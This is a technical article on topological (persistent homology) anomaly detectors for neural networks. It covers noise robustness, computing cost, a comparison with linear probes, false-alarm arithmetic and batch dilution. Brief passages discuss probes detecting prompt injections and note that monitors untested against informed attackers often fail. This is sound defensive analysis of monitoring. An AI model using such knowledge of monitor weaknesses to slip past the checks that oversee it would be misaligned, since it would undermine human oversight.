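A second experiment changed the kind of shape between training and testing. Turkeš and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether flat shapes were convex, using regular shapes, such as squares and circles, and dented versions of them. It was 100% accurate on new shapes of the same kind but 78% accurate on random ones, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on random shapes reached 85% on random shapes, so most of the 22-point drop came from random shapes being harder to classify, and the rest from the mismatch between training and test shapes.

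### The filtration and the summary

Turkeš, Nys and colleagues (2021), in *Noise robustness of persistent homology on greyscale images, across filtrations and signatures*, tested how much barcodes change when 1,000 MNIST images are altered. They used the images themselves rather than a network's activations. With a filtration based on pixel brightness, rotating the images by 90 degrees changed the pixel values by an average Euclidean distance of 2,708 but the H0 diagram by only 0.04. Gaussian noise changed the pixels by 413 and the diagram by 92. The stability theorem allows both results because it sets only an upper limit on how much the diagram can change for a given change in the pixels.

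How barcodes are compared also matters. Turkeš and Nys's group computed Vietoris–Rips barcodes for images with 10% of their pixels turned black or white, and for images with shot noise, which randomly varies the brightness of the digit itself. They measured the change in H0 in three ways, one of which used persistence images. A persistence image turns the barcode into a small grid of blurred dots, and here it gave extra weight to long bars.

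| Comparison | Black and white pixels | Shot noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Wasserstein distance between diagrams | 8.48 | 3.29 | 2.6 |
| Distance between persistence landscapes | 30.59 | 4.77 | 6.4 |
| Distance between persistence images | 163.86 | 22.72 | 7.2 |

Each row uses the same barcodes, but the relative effect of the two kinds of noise nearly triples. The last two comparisons also lack the usual stability guarantee, since it can fail for landscapes and persistence images under Euclidean distance.

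The many short bars that textbooks often treat as noise can hold most of the information, so favouring long bars isn't always wise. When the 2022 study estimated the curvature of a surface from H0 lifetimes, the mean squared error was 0.06 with all the bars and 0.21 with only the ten longest.

In the digit-recognition test, accuracy dropped by at least 35% in several settings, and every filtration lost accuracy under black-and-white pixel noise or shot noise in at least some cases. A classifier that used the raw pixels lost none under these kinds of noise, though it did much worse when the images were rotated or stretched. Barcodes are therefore robust to only some changes, and finding out which ones requires a test on the data in question.

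The choice of distance measure needs the same kind of test, because in Damrich's experiments it determined whether a noisy circle could still be found beyond about 30 dimensions.

### Computing cost

The Vietoris–Rips filtration needs on the order of $n^{k+2}$ simplices to find features up to dimension $k$ among $n$ points. The table gives the number of simplices of the highest dimension needed in each case.

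| Points | H0 (edges) | H1 (triangles) | H2 (tetrahedra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 11,175 | 551,300 | 20 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 41 billion |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11 billion | 12 trillion |

Doubling the number of points multiplies the edges by about four, the triangles by eight and the tetrahedra by 16. The standard algorithm's worst-case running time is cubic in the number of simplices, so doubling the points could make H1 take 512 times as long to compute. H0 avoids this because the spanning-tree method takes time nearly proportional to the number of edges, apart from sorting them.

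Good software does much better than the worst case. *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) describes Ulrich Bauer's Ripser as the fastest program known to the book's author. Ripser saves memory by storing only part of the large matrix that the standard algorithm processes. *Efficient Computation of Image Persistence* (2022) gives timings for a simplified version that computed features up to dimension 3. It took 31.4 seconds and 3.3 GB of memory for 192 points, and 126 seconds and 12.9 GB for 256 points, which is still a tiny cloud. The second data set needs about 4.3 times as many simplices and took four times as long, so time grew roughly in line with the number of simplices.

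Computing H1 takes fewer resources than computing higher-degree homology, but *Computation of degree-1 persistent homology on larger point-clouds* (2023) reports that Ripser still ran out of memory on some point clouds, on a machine with 128 GB.

*GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) introduced Ripser++, a version of Ripser for graphics processors that Datta and colleagues describe as up to 30 times faster than the original. If the time to compute H1 grows in proportion to the number of triangles, a 30-fold speed-up allows only about three times as many points in the same time. Datta and colleagues stopped at 150 images because larger samples made H1 too slow to compute 50,000 times, but their clearest result came from H0, which they say requires by far the least computation.

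Topological uncertainty uses only H0, but it needs a separate spanning tree for each input and layer. At the speeds Lacombe and colleagues measured on a laptop, computing the trees for one layer and a million inputs would take about eight hours. Loading the graphs into their software could add more than ten days, though they expect better software would remove most of this loading time.

### Comparison with a linear probe

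A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x)=w\cdot a(x)+b.$$

Here $a(x)$ is a layer's activation vector, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned from labelled examples. For a layer of 512 units, each probe score takes 512 multiplications. Computing all the Euclidean distances between $n$ activation vectors takes about $(n-1)/2$ times as many multiplications as running the probe on each vector. This ratio is about 75 for a batch of 150 and about 2,000 for a batch of 4,096, and computing the barcode takes further work.

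The probe also gives every input its own score. On prompt injections, probes from Abdelnabi's group reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the best layer, which leaves little room for improvement by a method that needs more computation. A probe needs examples of the anomaly, or of something like it, and may miss kinds of attack that its training data didn't cover. Topological uncertainty needs only normal data, which is an advantage over probes. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores share this advantage, so they are the fairer comparison for unfamiliar inputs.

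### False alarms

When anomalies are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. For a CIFAR-10 network with MNIST digits as the anomalies, topological uncertainty had a false positive rate of 25.4% at a true positive rate of 95%, one of its better results on images. At those rates, a monitor that checked a million inputs, 100 of them anomalies, would catch about 95 anomalies and raise about 254,000 false alarms.

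If anomalies are the positive class, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 anomalies but also flags 25.4% of the 999,900 normal inputs, or about 254,000, so about one alarm in 2,700 is real. If normal inputs are the positive class, the monitor flags 5% of them, or about 50,000. It also accepts 25.4% of the anomalies and catches about 75, so about one alarm in 670 is real.

Lacombe and colleagues don't state which convention they use. Their detector flags an input if its score is above a chosen quantile of the training scores. This fits the second convention slightly better, because a threshold at the 95% quantile accepts 95% of the training inputs, but it isn't conclusive. The table therefore gives results under both conventions for four kinds of anomaly.

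| Anomalies | Published false positive rate | If anomalies are positive: caught / false alarms | If normal inputs are positive: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 18.8% | 95 / 188,000 | 81 / 50,000 |
| MNIST | 25.4% | 95 / 254,000 | 75 / 50,000 |
| SVHN | 83.6% | 95 / 836,000 | 16 / 50,000 |
| Textures | 90.3% | 95 / 903,000 | 10 / 50,000 |

If the monitor catches 95 anomalies and at least one alarm in ten must be real, it can raise at most 855 false alarms. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, about 1/300 of 25.4%. If the normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, this requires an AUROC of about 0.9996.

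Linear probes have this problem too. Under the same assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would raise about 50,000 false alarms to catch 95 anomalies. So a high AUROC alone doesn't make any of these scores suitable as an alarm for rare events. Papers should also report how many anomalies a detector catches at very low false-alarm rates.

Measuring low false-alarm rates takes a lot of normal data. At a rate of 0.09%, only about nine of 10,000 normal inputs would score above the threshold, so the estimated rate would typically be off by about a third by chance alone.

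Raising an alarm only when two detectors agree can reduce false alarms. Suppose each detector catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. If their errors are independent, the combined monitor catches about 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 0.25% of normal inputs. A slow topological score could serve as the second detector, because it would run only on inputs that a fast first detector had flagged. But if both scores respond mainly to activation strength, they will often make the same mistakes, and the second check will remove few false alarms.

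### Dilution in a batch

Batch tests have a different weakness, because a few anomalies hardly change the average. In the batches of 150 images that Datta and colleagues measured, the 95% intervals for the mean H0 lifetime centred on 1.624 for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.366 for CIFAR-100, and the normal interval ended at 1.719. If the mean changes in proportion to the share $p$ of unfamiliar images, it leaves the normal interval when

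$$1.624+p\,(2.366-1.624)>1.719,$$

which means that $p$ has to exceed about 13%, or 19 of the 150 images. At that share the average batch is right at the limit, so the monitor would still miss about half of such batches. If batch means follow a bell curve with the normal batches' spread, catching 95% of them would take a share of about 24%.

This is only an illustration, because bars don't really mix this way. Each bar depends on nearby points, and an unfamiliar image may have different neighbours in a mixed batch than in a batch of only unfamiliar images. Its bar could be shorter if it is close to a cluster of normal images, or longer if no other unfamiliar images are nearby.

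With 100 anomalies in a million inputs, nearly 99% of batches contain no anomaly and almost all the others contain exactly one. Under the same assumption, one unfamiliar image raises the mean by 0.005, about a tenth of its normal standard deviation. One such image would push an average batch over the limit only if its bar were about 16 long, ten times the usual length. About 2.5% of normal batches exceed the limit by chance, causing around 170 false alarms in 6,667 batches.

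The longest bar would respond more strongly to a single distant image. But in Datta and colleagues' results, the longest bars of normal and unfamiliar batches overlapped in length, so this measure isn't an obvious replacement. Batch tests are better suited to changes that affect much of the traffic, such as a faulty camera or a new group of users.

### Informed attackers and live use

Gebhart and Schrater tested the topological detector against attacks designed to change the network's answer, but not to evade the detector. Detectors tested only against attackers who did not know about them have often failed later.

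Topological scores could also be tested on live traffic. Lacombe et al. and Datta et al. suggest practical uses for their scores, but they report experiments on fixed data sets and don't describe a monitor in use. An operator could run a topological score alongside an existing monitor for several weeks without acting on the score's alarms. Reviewing a sample of those alarms, and a random sample of the inputs that neither monitor flagged, would show whether the topological score finds problems that the existing monitor misses.
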